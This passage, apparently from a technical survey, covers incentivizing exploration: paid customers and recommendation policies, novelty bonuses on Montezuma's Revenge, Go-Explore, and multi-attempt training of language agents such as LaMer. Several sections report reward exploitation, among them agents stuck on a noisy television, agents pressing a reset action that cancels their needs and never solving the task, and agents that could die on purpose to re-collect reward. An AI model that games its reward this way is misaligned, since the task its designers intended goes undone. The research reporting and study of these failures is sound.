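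The principal allows for the delay by planning with a discount factor of 0.75 instead of 0.9, and picks the product with the highest Gittins index at that value. Frazier and colleagues proved that the best total at a smaller factor η is at least ((1 − γ)/(1 − η))² of the best total at γ. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.75, this ratio is 0.16. The slower plan spreads ten discounted customers over four discounted steps, so the total is 2.5 times larger, or 0.4 of OPT. Adding back the money, which the calculation counted twice, gives 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6.

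Han and colleagues describe the type of problem in which no policy can do better. One product reliably pays 1. There is an endless supply of others, of which one in M pays 0.25 × M forever, with M very large, and the rest pay nothing. An untested product is worth 0.25 on average to its buyer, so a customer must be paid 0.75 to test one. At γ = 0.9, buying the reliable product forever gives a total of 10, and testing until a jackpot turns up gives 25. Counting the benefit to later customers, each test yields 2.5 on average, which is 1.5 more than buying the reliable product once. A budget of 2.5 pays for 3⅓ tests (in discounted terms), which raise the total from 10 to 15, or 60% of 25.

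Customers only have to read the reviews and compare sums, while the principal has to estimate the value of every product, know how much later customers matter and calculate an index. The payments substitute well for customers' foresight because the principal has the long horizon and the statistics. Robert Kleinberg, one of the four researchers, told Concialdi that he sees the research less as practical advice for review platforms than as insight into why they work at all.

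### Steering by information

A platform can also have reviews that customers haven't seen. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced the problem of getting self-interested people to explore for others' benefit. In their approach, the platform doesn't publish everything it learns, and it gives each customer a recommendation that they are free to ignore. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, by Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, studies policies whose recommendations customers have good reason to follow even though they know how the policy works.

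For example, a familiar product might be worth 0.5 to customers with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, while a new product is worth 1 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. One purchase of either product reveals its quality, but only to the platform. The first customer buys the familiar product because its expected value is 0.45, compared with 0.2 for the new one.

If the familiar product turned out worthless, the platform honestly recommends the new one to the second customer. If the familiar product is worth 0.5, the platform recommends the new one with probability x, to test it. The customer can't tell which case applies. In the worthless case, which has probability 0.1, they gain 0.2 by following the recommendation. In the test case, which has probability 0.9x, they lose 0.3. Following the recommendation is worthwhile as long as 0.1 × 0.2 is at least 0.9x × 0.3, so x can be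 up to 7.4%.

The third customer has a further reason to obey. The platform may already have tested the new product on the second customer and found that it pays 1, in which case following the recommendation gains 0.5. The platform can therefore use a higher testing probability. These are the chances that it has tested the new product, given that the familiar one pays 0.5:

| After customer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
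|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a completed test | 7% | 17% | 30% | 48% | 71% | 100% |

The platform gets its answer by the seventh customer without paying anyone, but the customer who tries the unknown option bears an expected loss of 0.3. Under the payment scheme, the principal compensates that customer for the expected loss.

Customers have reason to follow a recommendation only if the adviser might know something that would change their minds. If they are certain that the familiar product has a payoff of 0.5, x is zero for the second customer and everyone after. Strong doubts about the new product also slow testing. If its chance of being good is 0.01 instead of 0.2, the platform needs 169 customers to be sure of a test.

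Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, found that the number of customers needed typically grows exponentially with the strength of their beliefs. The example suggests this happens because each further piece of evidence against a product divides its odds of being good by a similar factor, and the waiting time is roughly proportional to the inverse of those odds. The delay comes mostly at the start. According to *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*, Sellke and Slivkins proved that the recommendations of ordinary Thompson sampling become worth following once the platform has a modest number of initial samples of each option.

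All of this assumes that customers can do the calculation and trust the platform to stick to its announced policy. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) eases both assumptions by having the platform show each customer some of the past reviews instead of a bare recommendation. For instance, if small groups of early customers see only their own group's reviews, luck will lead different groups to settle on different products. Later customers who see all the groups' reviews then have evidence about each product. This still fails if people can read the hidden reviews on another site.

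### People who value money differently

Frazier and colleagues assume that money is worth the same to every customer, and Han and colleagues drop this assumption. If a customer values a unit of money at r units of payoff, the payment has to be (x − y)/r. A professional photographer, who loses a lot by using a poor camera, needs a bigger discount than an amateur. Someone with r = 0 won't respond to any offer.

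In the hard problem above, suppose the principal wants two customers in three to test products, which earns 80% of the optimum. If everyone has r = 1, the payments cost 20% of the optimum. If half the customers have r = 0.5 and the principal can tell who they are, it pays those with r = 1 first, because they accept less, and the cost is 25%. If it can't tell them apart, the cost is 30%, because some customers who would have accepted 0.75 get 1.5. Han and colleagues prove that better information about customers never lowers the guarantee. When the principal knows each person's r exactly, the best version of the lottery policy pays only customers whose r is above some threshold.

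Differences in taste can make payments less necessary. Chen, Frazier and Kempe (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users*, show that total regret can stay constant no matter how many customers arrive, because people with different preferences keep buying different products. The same effect kept both treatments in use at the clinic. It requires each product to be the favorite of at least some customers, as *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) points out.

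### Paid reviews and unseen choices

The payment theorems also assume that everyone sees the true result of each purchase, but a customer who got a discount may feel obliged to write a positive review. Suppose that in the 0.2 example a paid customer praises a worthless machine with probability β, and readers know this.

At β = 0.1, a positive review raises the probability that the machine is good from 0.2 to 0.71. The next customer tries it without being paid, and their honest review reveals whether it is good. The bias lowers the average payoff by 0.04, since 8% of the time that customer gets nothing instead of 0.5. Once β reaches 0.25, one positive review no longer makes the machine look better than the familiar one, so the principal has to pay for more tests. At β = 0.5, it takes three positive paid reviews before an unpaid customer will prefer it. At β = 1, paid reviews provide no information.

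Bias against a machine is worse than bias in its favor. Undeserved praise leads unpaid customers to buy the machine and expose its faults, but if paid customers criticize a good machine, perhaps because they never wanted it, no unpaid customer will buy it and correct the record.

The principal also has to see which option a person chose. Han and colleagues prove that a principal who can base payments only on outcomes can't get people to choose the best options to explore. Their example is a funding agency that can't tell whether a scientist reached a result by following an ambitious plan or by stumbling on it. A reward for good results goes just as much to people who did well on the safe route, so it gives nobody a special reason to take the uncertain one.

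### Products that change

In the model, a product's prospects change only when somebody buys it, which is also a condition of the Gittins theorem. Real products improve or get worse while nobody is buying them, and old test results lose their value.

In the 0.2 example, a test costs 0.3 and adds 0.1 on average to each later customer's payoff. Suppose there is a 10% chance before each new customer that the manufacturer replaces the machine with another whose quality is drawn afresh. A test result then stays valid for nine later customers on average and adds 0.9 in total, so the test is still worth paying for. If the chance is 25%, the result lasts for three customers on average and adds only 0.3, so the principal breaks even. If machines are replaced more often than that, the principal should not pay for tests.

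When products change slowly, the principal has to keep paying for occasional tests indefinitely. If products never changed, it could stop once customers had settled on the best one. But a product that failed its test last year may be the best today, and unpaid customers won't find out because its old reviews discourage them from trying it. To decide when to pay for a new test, the principal has to estimate how quickly each product changes.

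## Montezuma's Revenge: rewarding a game-playing agent for novelty

The online shop in the previous section had a list of products and could calculate which one was worth testing. Someone training a program to play video games usually has no such list, because the program is supposed to find its own way through many different games. The trainer can still reward the program for going somewhere new. Researchers call this reward a novelty bonus and developed it largely on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s.

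### Why the game was hard

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that most learning programs scored close to zero on average.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a program pressing buttons at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Beyond the first room, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes. In Laud and DeJong's terms, the reward horizon is in the hundreds, compared with five for the axe.

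### Ten right moves in a row

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, reduced the difficulty to a puzzle now known as DeepSea. An agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid. Each step takes it down one row and either left or right, so an attempt lasts N steps. The agent chooses between two buttons, and the one that moves it right varies from cell to cell. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability, and the agent reaches it only by moving right at every step.

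Random button presses reach the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ, or once in 1,024 attempts for ten rows. An agent that acts greedily 90% of the time and at random 10% of the time does worse. Once it has learned to avoid the small penalty for moving right, it moves right on one step in twenty, so ten right moves in a row take about ten trillion attempts.

A cleverer agent tries an action only if it expects an immediate reward or immediate information. Osband and colleagues call this myopic exploration. It fails when the useful information, like the reward, lies beyond the agent's horizon. The agent learns what both buttons do in the first cell by pressing one of them once. Moving right from that cell again brings a small penalty and no immediate information, so the agent stops doing it and is unlikely ever to open the chest.

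Deep exploration works because it also counts what an action will let the agent learn later. An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it sees otherwise, so it moves right wherever it knows how. A randomized agent applies Thompson sampling to whole plans. Before each attempt, it draws one plausible estimate of every action's long-run value and acts on it until the attempt ends.

| Way of exploring | Attempts needed, 10 rows | Attempts needed, 50 rows |
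|---|---|---|
| Greedy | never | never |
| Random button presses | about 1,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Seeking immediate information only | probably never | probably never |
| Optimistic | at most 10 | at most 50 |
| Randomized guesses | about 20 | about 100 |

The pattern holds for neural networks. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) gave three agents 10,000 attempts each at grids of 10 to 50 rows. Only the agent built on randomized guesses kept learning as the grids grew. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) added several novelty bonuses to the comparison. Only the paper's own method, which rewards the agent for uncertainty about its estimates of future reward, performed almost perfectly on both the fixed grid and a version with random outcomes.

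### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus pays for rarity. The agent keeps a count N(x, a) of how often it has taken action a in state x, and it values a state by

V(x) = max over a of [expected reward + γ × expected V(next state) + β/√N(x, a)],

where β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is inside the recursive formula, so the value of a state includes the bonuses available further on, reduced by γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0, only the bonus for the next action is left.

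Plain counts are of little use in a video game, because the same picture almost never appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimate a "pseudo-count" from a statistical model that learns how probable each picture is. Let ρ be the probability the model gives a picture, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same picture after seeing it once more. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of pictures seen. Solving for N gives

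N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing a picture once more raises the probability the model assigns it from 0.02 to 0.0297, the picture's pseudo-count is 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0208, the pseudo-count is about 24, because the model has already been trained on similar pictures. The bonus is 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count, so it is 0.5 for a completely new picture, about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and about 0.005 at 100.

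After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this bonus had seen 15 rooms, while the same agent without it had seen two. By 100 million frames, the agent with the bonus had an average score of 3,439, higher than any previously reported.

Episode length also mattered. Trainers often ended an episode whenever the player lost a life. In runs with a different learning method, Bellemare and colleagues' agent averaged 142 points with that rule and 1,127 without it. Under that rule, an agent does not count anything it might find with its next life.

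### Paying for surprise

Other bonuses pay for prediction errors. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen next, and the bonus is the size of the model's mistake:

bonus = |actual next state − predicted next state|.

A 2023 review by Latyshev and Panov, *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, places Pathak and colleagues' 2017 curiosity module in this group. The module predicts a compressed description of the screen instead of the raw picture. A second network shapes that description by learning to infer which action the agent took between two successive screens, so the description tends to omit details the agent can't influence, such as leaves moving in the background.

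A bonus for prediction error also rewards pure chance. In a thought experiment that Burda and colleagues call the noisy television, an agent finds a screen showing random static. It can never learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus never wears off and the agent keeps watching. Pathak's filter doesn't help if the agent can change the channel, because the picture then depends on its actions. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave curious agents a television and an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still found the goal.

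The same thing happened in Montezuma's Revenge without a television. Burda and colleagues used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous button press at random, which stops a program from memorizing one fixed sequence. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because at the boundary it could never predict whether its next step would take it across.

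Their own method, random network distillation (RND), has the agent predict something that involves no chance. A neural network f with fixed random weights turns each picture x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, trains on the pictures the agent has seen to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the squared error:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers have no meaning, but f always gives the same ones for the same picture, so the error shrinks as the agent sees more pictures of that kind.

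These were the average scores at the end of training in 2018:

| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next screen | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

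Burda and colleagues believed RND was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Training took about two billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play. But the bonus made little difference in three of the six games.

### The agent still has to cross familiar ground

A bonus gives the agent a reason to reach a place, but the agent may first have to cross many places that give almost no reward. In a two-row grid, the agent starts at the left end of the upper row, and a key lies ten moves to the right. At each cell the agent can move right or drop to the lower row, which ends the attempt. The bonus for entering a cell is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to that cell, including this one.

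A one-step agent enters whichever neighboring cell it has visited less. On its first attempt, the two cells beside the starting cell offer the same bonus, so it picks one at random. On the second attempt it takes the other, which makes the counts equal again. It therefore moves right from the starting cell on exactly half of its attempts, gets two cells along on a quarter of them, and reaches the key once in 1,024 attempts, no more often than an agent pressing buttons at random. After those 1,024 attempts, it has entered the cell to the right of the starting cell 512 times and the last cell only once. The last cell now offers a bonus of 0.71, but at the starting cell the agent compares only the two neighboring cells, which offer 0.04 each.

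An agent that adds up the bonuses from ten moves walks the whole row on its first attempt, because walking the row reaches ten new cells and dropping reaches one.

Discounting limits how far the agent will travel for a bonus. Suppose the agent can enter a neighboring cell for the 25th time, for a bonus of 0.2, or head for a new room, for a bonus of 1. The new room is d steps further away, across familiar ground that gives almost no bonus. The agent heads for the new room only if γᵈ is greater than 0.2.

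| γ | Largest extra distance the agent will cross |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 steps |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 160 |
| 0.999 | 1,608 |

Burda and colleagues applied a γ of 0.99 to the bonus and 0.999 to the game's own score. DQN and A3C, the two learning methods that Bellemare and colleagues extended, both originally used 0.99. By Murphy's conversion, an agent with a γ of 0.99 looks about a hundred steps ahead, which is only about seven seconds of play but far more than one step. The bonus supplied the rewards that the game left out, and the agents relied on this foresight to pursue them.

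RND also extended the horizon by counting bonuses past a "game over", so a risky jump toward a secret room wasn't valued less just because it might end the game. Score rewards had to stop counting at "game over", because otherwise an agent might collect an early reward, die on purpose and collect it again. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when it carried over between games.

Raising γ on the game's score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved results. Raising it on the bonus as well made them worse, although in runs rewarded only with the bonus, the agent had found more rooms with the longer horizon, up to 21 in one run. This may be because novelty wears off, so an estimate of the bonuses a thousand steps ahead can be out of date by the time the agent gets there.

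Almost every run failed to get past the end of the first level, a room behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key works once. To save two keys for the final room, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them earns an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward, and their agent made the right choice only rarely, by accident. They concluded that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not coordinated decisions over long periods.

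### The best reward for a limited agent

If an agent can't look far ahead, its designer might do better to give it a goal that differs from the designer's own. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg studied this as the optimal reward problem. The designer has a score to maximize and a set of candidate rewards to give the agent. The best candidate is

R* = the reward R for which an agent pursuing R earns the highest expected designer's score.

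The axe example from the first section shows why the answer depends on the agent. A bonus of slightly more than 1 for the first building step gains the designer of the four-step agent 11 units of wood, but gains nothing for the designer of the ten-step planner, which makes the axe anyway.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this idea on simulated agents limited in several ways, including how many steps ahead they could plan. They searched over rewards and found some that led the limited agents to score higher on the designer's goal than they did when that goal itself was their reward. For an agent that already acts perfectly on the designer's goal, no other reward can do better.

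In an earlier simulation by Singh, Lewis and Barto, the designer scored the agent only on how well it avoided hunger, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. The best reward function the search found also gave weight to not being thirsty.

The same reasoning can justify curiosity. If the designer of the two-row grid knows where the key is, a small reward for moving right gets even a one-step agent there on its first attempt. If the agent will face many grids with keys in different places, no fixed direction is worth rewarding, but rewarding visits to new places can help on average. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) cites this argument that curiosity helps an agent adapt to a wide range of problems.

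In the optimal reward problem, the foresight comes from the search over reward functions rather than from the agent. This requires running the agent with each candidate reward for long enough to measure the designer's score, which is easy in a small simulation but takes a lot of computation in a game that takes two billion frames to learn.

### Forgotten frontiers

Bonuses also run out in places the agent hasn't finished exploring. Suppose an agent starts between two long unexplored corridors. It goes partway down the left one, using up the bonuses there, and on a later attempt goes right and trains on what it finds. The rest of the left corridor is still new, but the path to it no longer earns a bonus, and the agent may no longer be able to get there.

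Ecoffet, Huizinga, Lehman, Stanley and Clune named this problem detachment. They also named a second problem, derailment, in which the random moves meant for exploration make an agent fail before it gets back to a promising place.

The Go-Explore algorithm (2019) separates returning to a known place from exploring beyond it. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, with a saved copy of the game at each one. It picks a place from the archive, loads the saved game and explores from there with random moves, adding any new place to the archive. In a second phase, a neural network learns to repeat the best routes in a game with random disturbances.

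Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about five times RND's score in the table above. With some added knowledge of the game, such as which room the player was in, it averaged more than 650,000. The agent loads a saved game to return to the edge of what it has explored, so it needs no long horizon to get there. This requires a simulator that the researchers can reset. A later version instead trained a network to travel back to a chosen place, which brings back part of the original difficulty.

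Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, also used novelty bonuses. It trained a family of policies with different bonus sizes and different discount factors, which set how far ahead each policy looked, and a bandit algorithm chose among them during training. It was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark.

### Bonuses across many games

Most of this progress came from one game that researchers had picked because bonuses might help there. In a 2020 conference paper, Ali Taïga and colleagues, including Bellemare, tested the bonuses more broadly. They paired each of several bonuses, including pseudo-counts, RND and Pathak's module, with the same learning algorithm, and compared them with the simple method in which the agent usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one.

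The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge but gave no meaningful advantage on the other hard games. On easy games, the bonuses that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than exploring through occasional random actions. Five times as much training didn't help on the hard games. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggested that changes in the networks and training methods might explain recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge better than the bonuses.

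Their result fits the theory. In a game where random play soon finds points, a novelty bonus pulls the agent away from scoring and toward whatever it hasn't seen. The right size for the bonus depends on the game, so a designer who uses one size for sixty games will choose the wrong size for many of them.

### Taking the bonus back

One way to limit the damage is to shrink the bonus during training until it disappears. Another is to ensure the bonus can't change which behavior is best. The shaping theorem in the first section guarantees this for a potential that depends only on the state, but a novelty bonus depends on everything the agent has seen so far.

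Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the theorem to such bonuses. When a designer adds reward in the theorem's form, the additions from step t to the end of an N-step attempt come to

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ(end) − Φ(now),

where Φ is the potential. The best behavior stays the same as long as the agent's present action can't change the expected value of this difference.

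We can put any bonus into this form by adding it to the reward as usual and then subtracting it at the last step. If an agent receives bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in a three-step attempt with γ = 1, we also subtract 1.75 at the last step. The agent's total novelty bonus is zero whatever it does, so it gains nothing by watching a noisy television for the whole attempt. In two small grid worlds, this method kept agents from settling on a worse behavior, and in some cases it sped up training.

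The guarantee covers only agents that look ahead to the end of the attempt. In a 100-step attempt, an agent with a ten-step window ignores the charge during the first ninety steps, and by then most of the charge is already fixed. It can therefore still get stuck watching the noisy television.

### A capped reward that still went wrong

A designer might instead cap the bonus, so that an agent can't gain much by exploiting it. Metoyer tested this in small grid worlds where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent has three "needs" that build up over time. Seeing something new relieves one, picking up an object relieves another, and opening a door relieves the third. The reward at each step is the drop in total need, so the agent can't collect more in a whole attempt than the 0.75 units of need it started with.

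Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs at once. Pressing it at the start yields 0.75. The agent can still solve the task afterward, and doing both yields at least 1.46 in every layout checked, so the best plan is to press once or twice and then fetch the key.

Agents trained with a standard learning method solved the task in 2 of 80 runs when the reset action was available and in 71 of 80 when it wasn't. They solved a second task in none of 20 runs with the reset action and in all 20 without it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents solved the first task in every run.

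The horizon was long enough in these experiments, since the shortest solutions to the first task took between 9 and 26 steps and γ was 0.99. Metoyer blames the learning process instead, because the agents kept acting almost at random and never learned the plan that their reward favored. The evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning method, and the results did not support 9 of the paper's 23 hypotheses, all fixed in advance. Still, the results mean that a designer can't judge a bonus only by asking what a perfect planner would do with it.

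### Curiosity in language models

Reinforcement learning on language models often has sparse rewards, as Montezuma's Revenge does. A model working on a mathematics problem may write thousands of words before a checker scores its final answer 1 or 0.

In 2025 Dai and colleagues tried a novelty bonus for models in this setting. One part rewarded answers to which the model assigned low probability. The other rewarded disagreement among several estimates of how well the answer would turn out, which plays a role similar to a visit count. They reported a gain of about 3 points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with the same training without the bonus. This gain is useful but far smaller than the jump from 2 rooms to 15 in Montezuma's Revenge. A bonus for improbable text also has a noisy-television problem, because nonsense is improbable too, and only the checker's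 reward keeps the model from producing it.

Entropy regularization, a common alternative, rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. Metoyer describes a study by Çağatan and Zhao, who trained language models in text versions of small grid worlds designed to test AI safety. The models settled on locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered safer ones. A small reward for variety had no effect, and a large one made training unstable.

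## Language agents trained to use one attempt to learn for the next

A novelty bonus rewards a model for doing something unusual, whether or not the result helps it later. If the model can have several attempts at the same task, a trainer can instead credit the early attempts with reward that the later ones earn. A failed attempt then receives credit if the model learns from it how to succeed.

### An arm that reveals the best arm

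The idea is older than language-model agents. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a small neural network on a bandit problem with 11 arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payoff showed which arm paid 5. For example, a payoff of 0.2 meant it was the second arm. The network had five plays before the researchers changed which arm paid 5.

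On the first play, an ordinary arm picked at random from the ten gives an average reward of 1.4 and the informative arm gives 0.55, so a one-step agent never chooses the informative arm. An agent that plays the informative arm first gives up 0.85 on average, then gets 5 on each of the other four plays, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that searches the ordinary arms one at a time gets an average total of 11.

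The researchers trained the network on its reward over all five plays and gave it its own last action and reward as inputs. With its weights frozen after training, the network played the informative eleventh arm once and then the best arm every time. Thompson sampling searched the ordinary arms instead. The network needed no bonus for playing the eleventh arm, because the training horizon was long enough for it to learn what the information was worth.

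### Three attempts at one task

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the same principle to a language model. Their method, LaMer, trains Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. In each trial, the model gets up to three attempts at a task, all starting from the same position. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The reflection and a record of the failed attempt go into its next prompt, but its weights don't change between attempts.

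Training maximizes the expected value of

g₀ + Γg₁ + Γ²g₂,

where g₀, g₁ and g₂ are the rewards of the three attempts. The ordinary discount factor γ still applies to the steps within each attempt. Γ (capital gamma) is a second discount factor, from 0 to 1, that applies between attempts.

A success is worth 10 and a failure 0. Suppose the model fails once and then succeeds. If the discount between attempts, Γ, is 0.6 and we ignore the discount within attempts, the actions in the failed attempt get a credit of 6. In ordinary training, which treats each attempt separately, they get none. LaMer also credits each reflection with the reward of the next attempt, so the model learns to write useful reflections.

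Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with several methods that train on single attempts. The strongest was GiGPO, which evaluates an action by comparing it with actions that other attempts took in similar situations. LaMer used the same algorithm to update the model, so the main difference between them was the horizon. For each task, GiGPO trained on 24 separate attempts and LaMer on eight trials of up to three attempts. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a trial must run one after another.

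The tests used three environments. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back out of a corner. MineSweeper has a 6 × 6 board with three hidden mines, and opening a mine ends the attempt. In Webshop, a simulated online shop, the model has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

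| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the gains on MineSweeper and Webshop.)

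The models differ most in how often they succeed after a failed first attempt. On MineSweeper, the GiGPO model went on to solve 6% of the boards it had failed on its first attempt, while the LaMer model went on to solve 40%. On Webshop the figures were 5% and 52%, and on Sokoban 3% and 17%.

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the LaMer model also did worse on its first attempt, as expected if it was using that attempt to explore. The pattern didn't appear on Sokoban, perhaps because the whole board is visible from the start.

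The low first score is not a reliable sign of exploration, however. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the MineSweeper and Sokoban experiments with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer was ahead from the first attempt, by 47.7% to 39.1% on MineSweeper. Training across attempts can evidently also make a model better at the game in general. The researchers point out that LaMer's models play more varied games than models trained on single attempts, but the untrained model's games were even more varied, and it solved few of the tasks.

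### Did the other models remember their failures?

In the table above, the GiGPO model made three attempts at the task with no memory of the earlier ones, so part of LaMer's advantage might come simply from having notes to read.

Jiang and colleagues checked this by giving the GiGPO model the same kind of memory. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 44.1% to 47.9% on Sokoban and from 55.1% to 60.4% on MineSweeper, and fell from 75.2% to 74.0% on Webshop. LaMer still led by 8, 14 and 15 points, respectively. Most of the gain therefore comes from training the model to use its attempts, although on Sokoban about a third came from the memory.

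The content of the memory matters too. LaMer models given only the records of their failed attempts solved 34.8% of Sokoban tasks, compared with 56.4% for models given only their reflections. On all three tasks, models given only reflections did slightly better than models given both.

LaMer kept its lead on boards with more boxes or mines than it had trained on, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban boards and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, against 58.1% for single-attempt training, and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, against 36.0%. Its lead was just as large on cleaning an object, a chore it had practiced, so it may have learned household tasks better rather than become better at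 exploring unfamiliar ones.

### When a trial ends at the first success

In LaMer, a trial stops as soon as an attempt succeeds, so the model earns 10, 10Γ or 10Γ² for succeeding on the first, second or third attempt, and nothing if all three fail. Information from earlier attempts can therefore lead to only one success, however many attempts remain, whereas a player who finds a good slot machine profits on every later play.

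Suppose the model's usual approach succeeds 40% of the time, independently on each attempt. It can also use an attempt just to look around, which fails for certain but guarantees success on the next attempt. These are the expected rewards of three plans, again ignoring the discount within attempts:

| Plan | Γ = 0.6 | Γ = 0.9 | Γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual approach every time | 5.96 | 7.33 | 7.84 |
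| Usual approach, then look around, then succeed | 6.16 | 8.86 | 10 |
| Look around, then succeed | 6.00 | 9.00 | 10 |

At Γ = 0.6, the model should guess first and look around only if the guess fails. At 0.9, it should look around immediately. At 1, both plans are equally good, because a failure does not reduce the return as long as a later attempt succeeds, and the objective is ten times the chance of success within three attempts.

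Because of the ending rule, the model also never has to choose between repeating something that works and risking something that might work better, as a slot machine player does. It explores only before its first success, so LaMer teaches it to learn from failure but gives it no practice at improving on a success.

If we put the measured MineSweeper success rates into the objective, LaMer's model scores higher than GiGPO's only when Γ is above about 0.36. Below that, GiGPO's model scores higher because its first attempt is better.

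Jiang and colleagues trained models with several values of Γ. A value of 0.6 gave the best results within three attempts on Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 was best on MineSweeper. A plausible reason is that a failed game of MineSweeper shows where a mine is, and the mine is still there on the next attempt. But a high Γ can also credit early actions with later successes they did little to cause. The trainer has to find the right value for each task by experiment.

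### How training can teach an agent not to explore

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) found that training an agent to maximize its total reward over several attempts can teach it to avoid exploring. Exploration raises the total only if the agent then makes good use of what it finds, which it can't do early in training. Its exploratory attempts therefore lower the total, so training makes them rarer, and the agent never gets the practice that would have made them worthwhile.

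One of their tasks is a dark grid with rewards at hidden places, which the agent can visit again in each of ten episodes. Each place gives a fixed reward between −4 and 2, and one place in three has a positive reward, which averages 1 per visit. An agent that steps on an unknown place in the first episode loses 1 on average. If it reliably returns to the good places, it gains an average of 9 × 1/3 = 3 over the remaining episodes. If it finds its way back only one time in five, it gains 0.6, which is less than it lost, so it would do better by standing still.

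Three existing methods that train on total reward fell into this trap, averaging 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2 on this task. Two of them produced agents that rarely moved. The third, HyperX, did poorly despite a novelty bonus that shrinks during training. When Norman and Clune removed the negative rewards, so that exploring carried no penalty, all three methods did reasonably well.

Their own method, First-Explore, trains two policies. One tries to earn as much as it can in an episode, using what it saw in earlier episodes. The other explores, and its reward depends on how well the first policy does afterward. After training, the researchers test different numbers of exploratory episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward. First-Explore earned 2.0 on the dark grid.

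Separating exploration from exploitation creates two problems. The exploring policy is rewarded only for the next episode of exploitation, so it undervalues an experiment that becomes useful only after another experiment, as with the noisy slot machine that needed two wins in a row. It also isn't trained to avoid losses while exploring. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that tries a new recipe and damages the kitchen, despite a penalty for damage.

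LaMer is less exposed to this trap because a failed attempt earns 0 instead of a negative reward, so the model gives up only its chance of succeeding immediately. A model could still fall into the trap if it usually succeeds with a safe approach and can't yet use its own notes.

### Paying for information as it arrives

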